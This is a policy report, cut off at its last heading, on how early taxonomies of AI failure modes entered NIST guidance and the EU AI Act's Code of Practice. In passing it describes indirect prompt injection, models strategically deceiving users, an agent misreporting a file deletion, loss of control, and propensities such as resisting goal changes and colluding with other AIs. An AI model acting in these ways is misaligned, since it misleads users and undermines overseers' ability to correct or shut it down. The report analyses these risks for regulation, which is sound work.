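# Risks of fixing early failure-mode taxonomies into AI standards and regulation

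## What a failure-mode taxonomy is, and where hallucination, bias and toxicity came from

A failure-mode taxonomy is a list that names, defines and often groups the ways a technology goes wrong. Researchers wrote several of the most influential lists for artificial intelligence around 2021, when language models mostly just continued a piece of text. Standards bodies and legislators have since written many of their entries into guidance, technical standards and law, which this report calls codification. Three entries recur often. Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Harmful bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts groups of people that puts some of them at a disadvantage. Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive text.

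Models now also work as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. One worry is that officials will adopt a fixed list of failure modes early in a technology's life, when people know least about it. The opposite worry is that without a fixed list, nobody has to check anything.

### Four parts that age separately

A category in an official text can have four parts: a name, a definition of what it covers, an indicator (the number, test or threshold that stands for it in practice) and a duty to act on it. Official texts add the duty, while the first three parts follow a distinction from the social sciences that *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) applies to toxicity research. The distinction is between a broad concept, the explicit construct that researchers make of it, and the instrument used to measure it.

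Suppose a regulator had ruled in 2021 that a company training a language model must keep toxic output below one per cent. The rule would have defined "toxic" as rude enough to make people leave a discussion, and counted any output scoring above 0.5 on Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, as toxic. By the end of 2026, each part of the rule would have a different problem. The indicator would be about to disappear, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The definition would still make sense on a comment page, but a person alone with a chatbot has no discussion to leave. The name would be less established, since none of the twelve risks in the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024)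 is called toxicity. The duty would fall on the company that trained the model, even if a different company built the agent that sent the offending message.

Something like that last problem arose with the EU's AI Act, which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, as part of their duty to look for it. Bias can also arise in systems outside the high-risk class, and from the actions of deployers, the organisations that use a system. Legislators therefore extended the permission to deployers and to those other systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), without needing a new word for bias. Because a rule's scope can need updating when its terms do not, critics who call a category "out of date" should say which part they mean.

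### Toxicity: a comment filter becomes a model test

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to moderate reader comments. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, so the tool's measure of toxicity already differed from the definition before anyone applied it to a language model.

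In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for human readers, so they used Perspective and labelled a text toxic if its score passed 0.5. They drew 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. Five models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two variants of a model called CTRL) wrote 25 continuations for each prompt. For non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was between 44 and 60 per cent depending on the model, with GPT-3 at 50. For toxic prompts, it was between 82 and 90 per cent.

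These figures sound alarming, but they depend a good deal on the choice of 25 tries. If each continuation of a prompt independently has probability *p* of crossing the line, the chance that at least one of the 25 crosses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25, which reaches one half when *p* is only about 2.7 per cent. Either the single-try or the 25-try probability can reasonably be reported, but a rule requiring "toxic output below one half" would mean something very different for each.

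The cut-off was chosen for convenience. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real body of text, and note that other researchers used cut-offs such as 0.7. Gehman's team checked the tool by hand and agreed with it on 88 per cent of 100 web documents and 80 per cent of 100 texts by GPT-2. Samples of 100 are small, but the correlation also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65, which suggests that a filter for human comments worked less well on machine text. Gehman's team also warned that such tools overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity.

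The warnings did not slow adoption, and researchers made Perspective a standard tool without any regulator asking them to. Google researchers used the same prompts and scorer to test a model in *GLaM* (2021), and Liang and colleagues built Perspective into HELM, a broad suite of model tests, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Hartmann and colleagues searched for papers that use or study Perspective and found 61 that evaluated language models with it and another 29 that filtered training data with it.

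### Bias: error rates and stereotypes

Bias entered the lists from fairness research, which predates chatbots and covers more than text. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocational harm from representational harm, a distinction the field still uses. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a group, whether or not anyone loses an opportunity as a result.

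Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, studied software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one standard test set of faces and 86.2 per cent of another. A product could do well on such a test while failing many of the people who hardly appear in it. So they built a new set balanced by gender and skin type and used it to test three commercial products. The products were wrong most often about darker-skinned women. Averaging the results over all women, or over all darker-skinned people, would have partly hidden this.

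The usual indicator of bias in language models is very different. *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish et al., 2021), contains 58,492 examples generated from hand-written templates, and each template is based on a documented bias. Every question comes in two forms. In the first, the text leaves the answer open and the model should choose "unknown"; in the second, an added passage supplies the answer. A model loses marks if it picks the stereotyped person in the first form. A separate bias score runs from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

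Liang and colleagues give the example of a 72-year-old who takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while the grandson asks for one at the front. The question is who is hearing impaired, and they list the grandson as the desired answer. One could fairly argue that "not enough information" is a better answer, since their choice of seats doesn't show who is hearing impaired, so writing an answer key also involves judgement.

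Researchers still use *BBQ*. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) applies it to small language models, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses it to test a method for reducing bias on questions about gender, nationality and religion. *BBQ* counts multiple-choice answers that lean towards a stereotype, whereas the photograph test counts errors by group. Both results are called bias, but a regulator can infer almost nothing about one from a good score on the other.

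### Hallucination: from unfaithful to false

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the term "hallucination" first appeared in computer vision. There it had a positive meaning and referred to filling in plausible detail, for instance when sharpening a low-resolution image. Language researchers later used it to describe an error.

In machine translation, "hallucination" meant fluent output with no connection to the source sentence. Annotators for *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. An automatic test from Lee and colleagues (2018) uses BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. In the version that *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes, a model hallucinates if its normal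 translation scores at least 20 and its translation after a small disturbance scores no more than 3. This test wouldn't work on a chatbot's answer about tax law, because there is no reference translation to compare it with.

Research on summarisation produced a definition that was more widely adopted. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if any span of it lacked support in the source document. An intrinsic hallucination distorts the document's content, and an extrinsic one adds information not found there. Three annotators each judged one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the journalists themselves. They found hallucinations in more than 70 per cent of the summaries, and over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

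The rest were true. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article didn't give the year, and the journalist's own summary also added it. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable, even desirable, but noted that the field had no consensus. The annotation scheme in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) included a separate label for them.

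Ji and colleagues chose "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" as the broadest definition of hallucination and warned that usage differed by task. They wrote that question answering had no standard definition yet and that work on it mostly treated world knowledge as the source. This changes the meaning greatly, because output that is unfaithful to world knowledge is false. NIST also used falsity in its short definition, which describes confidently stated but erroneous or false content, and chose the name "confabulation". Its longer explanation also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input. The true but unsupported "2016" is therefore a hallucination for a summarisation researcher, but it falls outside NIST's short definition and arguably inside the longer one.

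### One list for all of them

By 2021 these literatures had separate conferences, tests and vocabularies. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, brought them together. The team, mostly at DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
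- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as misplaced trust in a human-sounding system
- automation, access and environmental harms

The taxonomy classified each risk as observed or anticipated. It gave toxic language its own entry, with a note that the term has no single agreed definition. It split bias into three entries: stereotypes and unfair discrimination, exclusionary norms, and lower performance for some groups. It placed hallucination under misinformation, as the spreading of false or misleading information.

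Weidinger and colleagues stated the limits of their list, so it would be unfair to blame them for how others later used it. They worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and called it "a snapshot in time" that would need updating. They left out risks that depend on capabilities several years away, risks specific to one application, and risks from models that combine language with vision or robotics.

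*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many published taxonomies, used a 2022 version of the taxonomy by Weidinger's team as its starting framework, partly because that paper and its companions were among the most cited in the repository's review. In February 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, recommended peer-reviewed research on language-model risks to NIST as a starting point for a harm taxonomy (CDT, 2024). NIST's profile cites both Weidinger's team and Ji's survey. A citation does not prove that an entry came from a particular paper, but officials plainly knew of this literature.

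### From guidance to law

How much a category binds a developer depends on the kind of document that holds it.

| Kind of document | Example | What a developer has to do | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | NIST's generative AI profile | Nothing; it may pick among suggested actions | None directly |
| Consensus standard | A standard from ISO, the international standards body | Meet the requirements if it wants to claim conformity | No certificate, and perhaps no contract with a customer who wants one |
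| Harmonised standard | A European standard that the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal | Follow it, or show by other means that it meets the law | Loss of the presumption of conformity |
| Statute | The EU AI Act | Comply | Fines, or withdrawal of the product from the market |

Presumption of conformity is the rule that whoever follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Article 40 of the AI Act applies it to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. If a developer has followed the standard, an authority that disputes its compliance has to explain why. Otherwise, the developer must build its own case from the text of the law. The standard is formally voluntary, but few companies will want to give up this advantage, so a technical committee's wording can come close to having the force of law without a parliament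 voting on it.

The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement. A standard might be presented as covering risk management and list nine failure modes. A developer that checks for all nine but ships a system with a tenth may still benefit from the presumption, unless the standard also requires it to look for unlisted risks. This case is still partly hypothetical because the standards have been delayed, which the European Union gave as one reason for amending the Act in July 2026.

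### Three suspected harms, and what would count as evidence

The first suspected harm is ageing, where the official wording stays the same as the technology changes. The second is distorted measurement, where developers improve the indicator instead of what it is meant to measure. The third is the blind spot, where nobody has a duty to look for a new failure because it isn't on the list.

An official text would show evidence of ageing if it kept a definition or threshold that researchers had abandoned and people still relied on the text. An old publication date alone would not be enough. Quick revisions would count against the claim that a text has aged, as would wording broad enough to cover new cases without revision.

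It is harder to show that codification distorts measurement. Evidence could include scores improving on a listed test but not on independent tests of the same harm, or developers dropping unlisted tests after a list appears. But many researchers relied on the same flawed tool, Perspective, without any law requiring it. Critics of codification would therefore have to show that this reliance increased after the category became official, or that it lasted longer than it otherwise would have.

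An incident that fits no category, and that no company had to test for or report, would be good evidence that official lists create blind spots. A general duty to look for unlisted risks would be evidence against this, provided companies find such risks because of it. CDT goes further in favor of lists, claiming that a menu of known risks with matching safeguards frees people to spend their time on novel ones. If so, companies working from an official list should find more new failures than companies without one.

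## How the categories entered NIST's guidance

NIST wrote its guidance in two stages, eighteen months apart. Congress had requested the first document through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and lists hardly any failures. Such a system is safe, "valid and reliable", resilient against attacks and faults, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed". People can also understand what it does and hold somebody accountable for it.

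Only the last of these seven characteristics names a failure, and the word "managed" implies that some bias will remain. Hallucination and toxicity are not among the seven, though a model that invents court cases is plainly not "valid and reliable."

The rest of the framework is a procedure in which an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility ("govern"), works out which risks its system poses in context ("map"), measures them and manages them. The organisation decides for itself how much risk to tolerate. NIST warned that people can oversimplify or game measurements of risk, and it called the framework a living document, with a formal review due by 2028. According to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months.

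General terms like "valid and reliable" go out of date slowly. That phrase applies to an agent that books flights as well as it did to the text predictors of 2021. But an engineer can't run a test for "safe", so the framework needed more specific text under these terms, which goes out of date sooner.

### The twelve risks

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to have NIST write a companion to the framework for generative AI. NIST released the final text on 26 July 2024. Its public working group had more than 2,500 members, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*, but NIST limited the group to four topics: governance, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), testing before release, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mostly address those topics, so a risk that fitted none of them was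 likely to get few actions, however serious it was.

The finished profile contains these twelve risks:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- Confabulation: in NIST's words, "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", which may mislead or deceive users
- Dangerous, violent, or hateful content: incitement, threats, advice on self-harm, and stereotyping material
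- Data privacy: leaks and unauthorised use of personal information
- Environmental impacts: the effects of the computing power that models need
- Harmful bias or homogenization: amplified prejudice, worse performance for some groups, and outputs that are too alike
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming attached to it
- Information integrity: easier production of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns
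- Information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets
- Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content: sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent
- Value chain and component integration: data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted

Only some of these risks are failure modes. Confabulation is a model error, but the weapons entry mostly concerns what a person might do with a model that works correctly. NIST acknowledged this mixture in a footnote, which offered one way of sorting the risks into malfunctions, misuse and effects on society, with data privacy under all three. A company that reads the list as a checklist of model faults will therefore misidentify the source of several risks.

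### The word "toxicity" disappears

NIST had grouped some of these risks differently in its April 2024 draft, one of four documents on which it sought public comment under the executive order (NIST, 2024). JD Supra listed "toxicity, bias, and homogenization" among the draft's categories. In the final text, NIST kept bias with homogenisation and put hateful and stereotyping content in the third category. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* gives the draft's name for that category as "dangerous or violent recommendations". The final text's footnote sorting the risks still uses the old name, apparently by mistake.

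The word "toxic" now appears only in the title of an article in the reference list. The tests seem to have changed less than the label. One action suggests three benchmarks for bias and hateful content: "Bias Benchmark Questions", "Real Hateful or Harmful Prompts", and Winogender Schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The first is presumably *BBQ*. No well-known benchmark has the second name, which looks very much like RealToxicityPrompts after an editor replaced the word "toxicity" throughout the document. If so, NIST dropped the category's name but kept its indicator, under a title that readers can't look up. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of prompts from 2020 that used Perspective to score the results.

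NIST also cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400 in the draft to 212. Tech Policy Press's *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* accepted that the long draft needed trimming, but objected that the actions on bias had become less specific, including those on how to evaluate discrimination and involve the people affected. The complaint is fair, but guidance that names fewer methods also has fewer to keep up to date.

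### Confabulation, from definition to action

NIST explained in a footnote why it chose the word "confabulation". Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphise the system. NIST considers anthropomorphising a risk in itself because it "can inappropriately attribute human characteristics to non-human entities".

The replacement, "confabulation", has the same problem. Doctors use the word when some patients with memory loss fill the gaps with invented memories and believe them. It fits language models better in one respect, because hallucination is a fault of perception and a language model's fault is in its output. But most researchers and companies still say "hallucination", so anyone comparing NIST's text with published test results has to translate between the two terms.

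NIST tags each of the 212 actions with the risks it addresses, and 18 have the confabulation tag. These 18 include setting minimum performance thresholds before deployment, checking the sources and citations in a model's output, and not judging a system on anecdotes. NIST also suggests that, after release, organisations record errors and near misses, and retrain or retire models that perform outside defined limits. It gives no number for any threshold and names no hallucination benchmark. In one action, it does ask for evidence that each metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. This is a sensible precaution against the distorted measurement that critics of fixed lists fear.

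The tags are less dependable than the advice. NIST suggests comparing answers with known facts and fact-checking them, two of the most direct ways to catch a false answer, but tags both only as information integrity. A compliance team that worked through only the actions tagged "confabulation" would miss them. About 70 actions are tagged as information integrity, roughly four times as many as confabulation, and a large share of them concern content provenance, one of the working group's four topics.

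NIST's guidance names confabulation and defines it broadly, but sets no official indicator for it and imposes no duty. The entry therefore contains little that could become outdated. However, two companies can both follow the guidance on confabulation faithfully and have no results that a customer could compare.

### Agents, deception and loss of control

Developers were already building agents on top of language models in July 2024, but the word "agentic" does not appear in the profile, and "autonomous agents" appears only once, in a list of security threats. NIST did cover some risks that are important for agents. It described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, and noted that researchers had used it to steal data and run malicious code. It also warned about weak access control in plugins. These risks start with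 an attacker or a careless supplier, and the profile has no entry for an agent that exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved.

NIST discusses deception by models under confabulation. It gives the example of a model that falsely claims to be human, and calls the extent to which models can deceive people an emerging area of study. Its reference list includes a 2023 report by Scheurer and colleagues, whose title states that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure, so NIST knew of evidence for more than factual errors. A false report about what an agent has just done would arguably fit the definition of confabulation, since it is false content that misleads a user. But the suggested remedies fit such a report badly, because checking citations will not reveal that an agent deleted a file and then said the file was safe.

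Loss of control is not on the list either, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI, had asked for a closely related category. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), sent to NIST on 1 June, proposed a separate category for misalignment, meaning that a system's objectives or behaviour do not match what people value, intend or expect. The draft had mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration, but MIRI argued that it did not belong there because such problems can arise without any human interaction. NIST removed the phrase from that category's definition and did not add the new category. Only a passing reference to "misalignment between systems and users" remains, in an appendix.

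Several of the precautions MIRI wanted are in the final text, some almost word for word, though other commenters may have proposed similar wording, so MIRI's influence is hard to judge. NIST suggests protocols for deactivating a system when necessary, warning systems for use in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold, and reviews of why a system originally seemed safe to deploy. But NIST tagged these actions with risks such as information security and intellectual property, so a company can set up deactivation protocols without asking whether its own model might behave in ways that require them. NIST also left out MIRI's proposal to test whether a system can evade or manipulate its evaluations.

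NIST said it included only risks with an existing base of evidence and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That rule is defensible for official guidance, and MIRI itself conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment dangerous. But NIST applied the rule unevenly. It gave weapons a separate category but did not give misalignment one, even though its discussion of weapons opens with what generative AI may make possible "in the future" and reports that recent studies had found minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine.

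A careful company could still find unlisted failures by following the profile. NIST suggests exercises to identify "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes", a process for spotting emergent risks, and response plans that allow for unanticipated uses. These suggestions are the start of an open-ended duty, but the guidance is voluntary, so companies don't have to follow them.

### Who can change the list

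Legislators can give voluntary guidance legal force without NIST's agreement. If a state lets a company defend itself against a claim by proving that it followed NIST's profile, the company has a strong reason to carry out the suggested actions and keep records of them, and a weaker reason to spend money on anything else. If the statute cites the July 2024 text, courts will keep applying the risks listed then until the legislature amends it. If it cites the latest version, the defence can keep up with the technology, but whoever controls the next edition can change the state's law without a vote in its legislature.

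The framework's next edition is already a political matter. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and his administration published an AI Action Plan on 23 July. According to the notice in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the plan tasked NIST with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

How much the instruction would remove depends on how literally NIST reads it. It concerns the 2023 framework, but officials could apply the same edit to the profile. Misinformation is part of the profile's definition of information integrity, the tag on about a third of all its actions, but most of those actions would work just as well without the word. Under environmental impacts, NIST wrote about energy and carbon emissions but never used the phrase "climate change", so officials could keep that category if they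 read the instruction literally or delete it if they read it broadly. The effect on harmful bias is the hardest to predict. A model that performs worse for some groups is unreliable for them regardless of one's view of diversity programmes, but officials could easily decide that the category falls under DEI.

NIST was still working on the revision a year later. In June 2026 the main web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a one-line notice that version 1.0 was being revised, and its resource centre's page carried a similar notice on 21 August. The online edition still displayed the old executive summary below the notice in August, including the statement that responsible AI should produce technology that is "equitable and accountable". Material around the framework changed sooner. In January 2025 the web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) directed readers to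 a State Department guide on AI and human rights, but that reference was gone by June 2026.

This is some evidence against the fear that official lists never change, since an administration can order changes to this one well before the review planned for 2028. But the only changes NIST specifies in its notice are deletions, and the reason for them is not that the failures have stopped. Nothing in the notice concerns agents, which became far more capable during the revision.

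The administration has also renamed AI. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, published as The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the executive branch has called it "super intelligence", or SI. By mid-November the web page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* described "Generative SI" as technology that can generate text, images, videos or other data, a description that fits any generative AI model of 2023. The draft guidance linked from the page still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. NIST also applied the new term to working sessions it had held in April and May, before the order.

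Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any person. A newcomer could therefore mistake NIST's advice on securing an ordinary chatbot for advice about something much more powerful, or ignore it as irrelevant. Companies whose contracts refer to "AI" will also want to check that guidance on "SI" covers the same systems.

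## How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice list risks

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so NIST could let companies choose which risks to address. The EU AI Act is a law that carries fines, so legislators had to decide which products and companies each duty covers. For AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, the Act does this mainly by listing uses. For general-purpose models, which many companies build into their own products, it defines risk broadly and gives some examples.

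### Uses for systems, effects for models

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build face-recognition databases. Annex III lists areas in which a system generally counts as high-risk, such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk because of its purpose, whatever model it runs on and however it might fail, including in ways researchers have not yet discovered. But a harmful new use falls outside Annex III until somebody adds it.

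The provider of a high-risk system must then meet general requirements. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. A hiring program that invents a qualification is inaccurate, so an authority could act against it without a separate category for hallucination.

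The list of uses had a gap before legislators had finished it, because a general-purpose model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus has no particular use to list. The Commission's initial draft had no rules for such models, and the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* connects the later addition of these rules with the rapid spread of generative AI.

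Article 3(65) of the Act defines "systemic risk" for the most capable of these models. The risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

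Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, what the definition covers changes as models improve. Suppose only three models can find serious flaws in banking software this year, but fifty can in two years, when the best models can do harder things. The danger to banks would have grown but would be harder to describe as specific to the most advanced models.

### One list in three documents

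The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives the official text of the Act's examples of risks. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not itself create duties. This one does not use the words "hallucination" or "toxicity". The nearest phrases are "model reliability" and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

Legislators presented many of the examples as risks that "international approaches" had identified, and their sources can be traced quite precisely. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) describes the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the US government on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five matters that the companies would examine closely when red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find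 weaknesses. In October 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies adopted a longer version for developers everywhere in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Recital 110 includes all seven of the G7's risks in the same order.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "design, acquisition, or use" | "design acquisition, or use" | "design acquisition, or use" |
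| Hacking | Notes that the same skills help defenders | Keeps the note | Drops the note |
| Tool use | Control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | As in the G7 text |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models | As in the G7 text |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" |
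| Disinformation and privacy | Not on the red-teaming list | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same words |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | "an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same words |
| Misuse and misalignment | Not on the list | Not on the list | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The recital also copies mistakes from the G7 text. Both omit the comma after "design" that appears in the Washington text, and both contain the phrase "an entire domain activity", which presumably lacks an "of". EU legislators also added a new error, "the ways in vulnerability discovery". The recital's one new item closely follows a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

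Reusing the list was not improper, since the EU takes part in the G7 and a company benefits if governments ask it about the same risks in the same words. But the list's function changed. In July 2023 it was a red-teaming agenda for seven companies and for models more powerful than GPT-4. Less than a year later it was part of a statute, as a guide to what "systemic risk" means for any company that sells an advanced model in the EU.

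Copying also makes agreement between official lists weaker evidence that a risk is important than separate judgements would be. Three documents name self-replication, but two of them largely repeat the first, including its problem with a comma.

### Four versions of the Code of Practice

The definition and examples don't specify what a company should test. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, with comments from hundreds of participants in industry, universities and civil society. Only the chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

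Signing the Code is voluntary. The Act attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that presumption as the reward for signing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that following the Code would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing still gives a company a ready-made way to show how it meets the law. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta had refused to sign. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

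The list of mandatory risks became shorter as the drafting went on:

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory, except where somebody misuses the model on purpose |
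| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names six systemic risks and then asks readers what should decide whether a risk is systemic, so the list came before agreement on how to choose its entries. The draft also lists propensities, meaning things a model tends to do as distinct from things it can do. These include "Bias" and "Confabulation", which is NIST's term.

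Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out criteria for listing risks. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it spreads quickly or is irreversible. The rest were practical: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can assess it, and whether anyone has shown that assessment is possible. The first framework named was the Hiroshima code, so a risk's presence on one official list had become a reason to add it to the next. The drafters also named reports from the UN and the OECD and an international scientific report, which makes the reasoning less circular. A newly discovered failure would still do badly on all three practical tests.

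The drafters also replaced "confabulation", the term NIST had chosen only months earlier, with a tendency to "hallucinate", which they put in quotation marks. They removed the separate entry for automated AI research and made it one example of how people might lose oversight of AI. They explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

The third draft, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025, removed discrimination from the mandatory list, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft instead listed it among risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

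### How a signatory identifies a risk

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), has two routes by which a risk can require assessment. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- CBRN: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes one more damaging
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
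- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure
- Harmful manipulation: somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The company has to search for any other risks itself. It starts from five broad types of risk, which are the five kinds of effect in the Act's definition, and lists the risks that its model might pose. The Code gives examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, and hateful or false content. The company must also consider incidents and near misses, what it learns after release, and information from the EU's AI Office.

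Next, the company analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list. The three essential characteristics restate the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The possible sources are listed as 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 features of the model's design or surroundings, such as access to tools. The company then decides which risks are systemic, writes scenarios for them, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

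The list of propensities includes hallucination, in an entry that also covers producing misinformation and obscuring sources. It has a separate entry for "discriminatory bias" but none for toxicity, although hateful content is among the examples of risk. The other propensities include resisting changes to the model's goals, acting without regard for the law, and colluding with other AI systems. A year earlier, NIST had no entry for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, but the EU's drafters included at least some of the failures that agents make possible.

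None of these propensities leads to a duty by itself. If a hospital used a model that sometimes invents drug doses, the model's developer would have to consider hallucination as a source of risk and public health as the kind of harm. The developer could then argue that the risk isn't systemic, since older and weaker models also invent doses, probably more often. The AI Office might answer that hospitals trust a model with doses only once it is very capable, so the harm depends on high capability even if the error does not. Both readings of "specific to high-impact capabilities" are reasonable, and the Code doesn't specify which applies.

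The specified risks also face a stricter test. For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers may also include propensities. For any other risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Capability tiers work well for questions such as how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but less well for bias, because a model can treat people unfairly at any level of skill.

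The Code requires companies to include open-ended testing in their model tests, with the aim of finding unexpected behaviour. However, companies do this testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified, so it is not quite a general search for unknown failures. Whether a company finds such failures depends heavily on how widely it looks when it compiles its first list of risks, and on whether it revisits that list when it sees something unexpected.

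### Whether the list favours speculative risks

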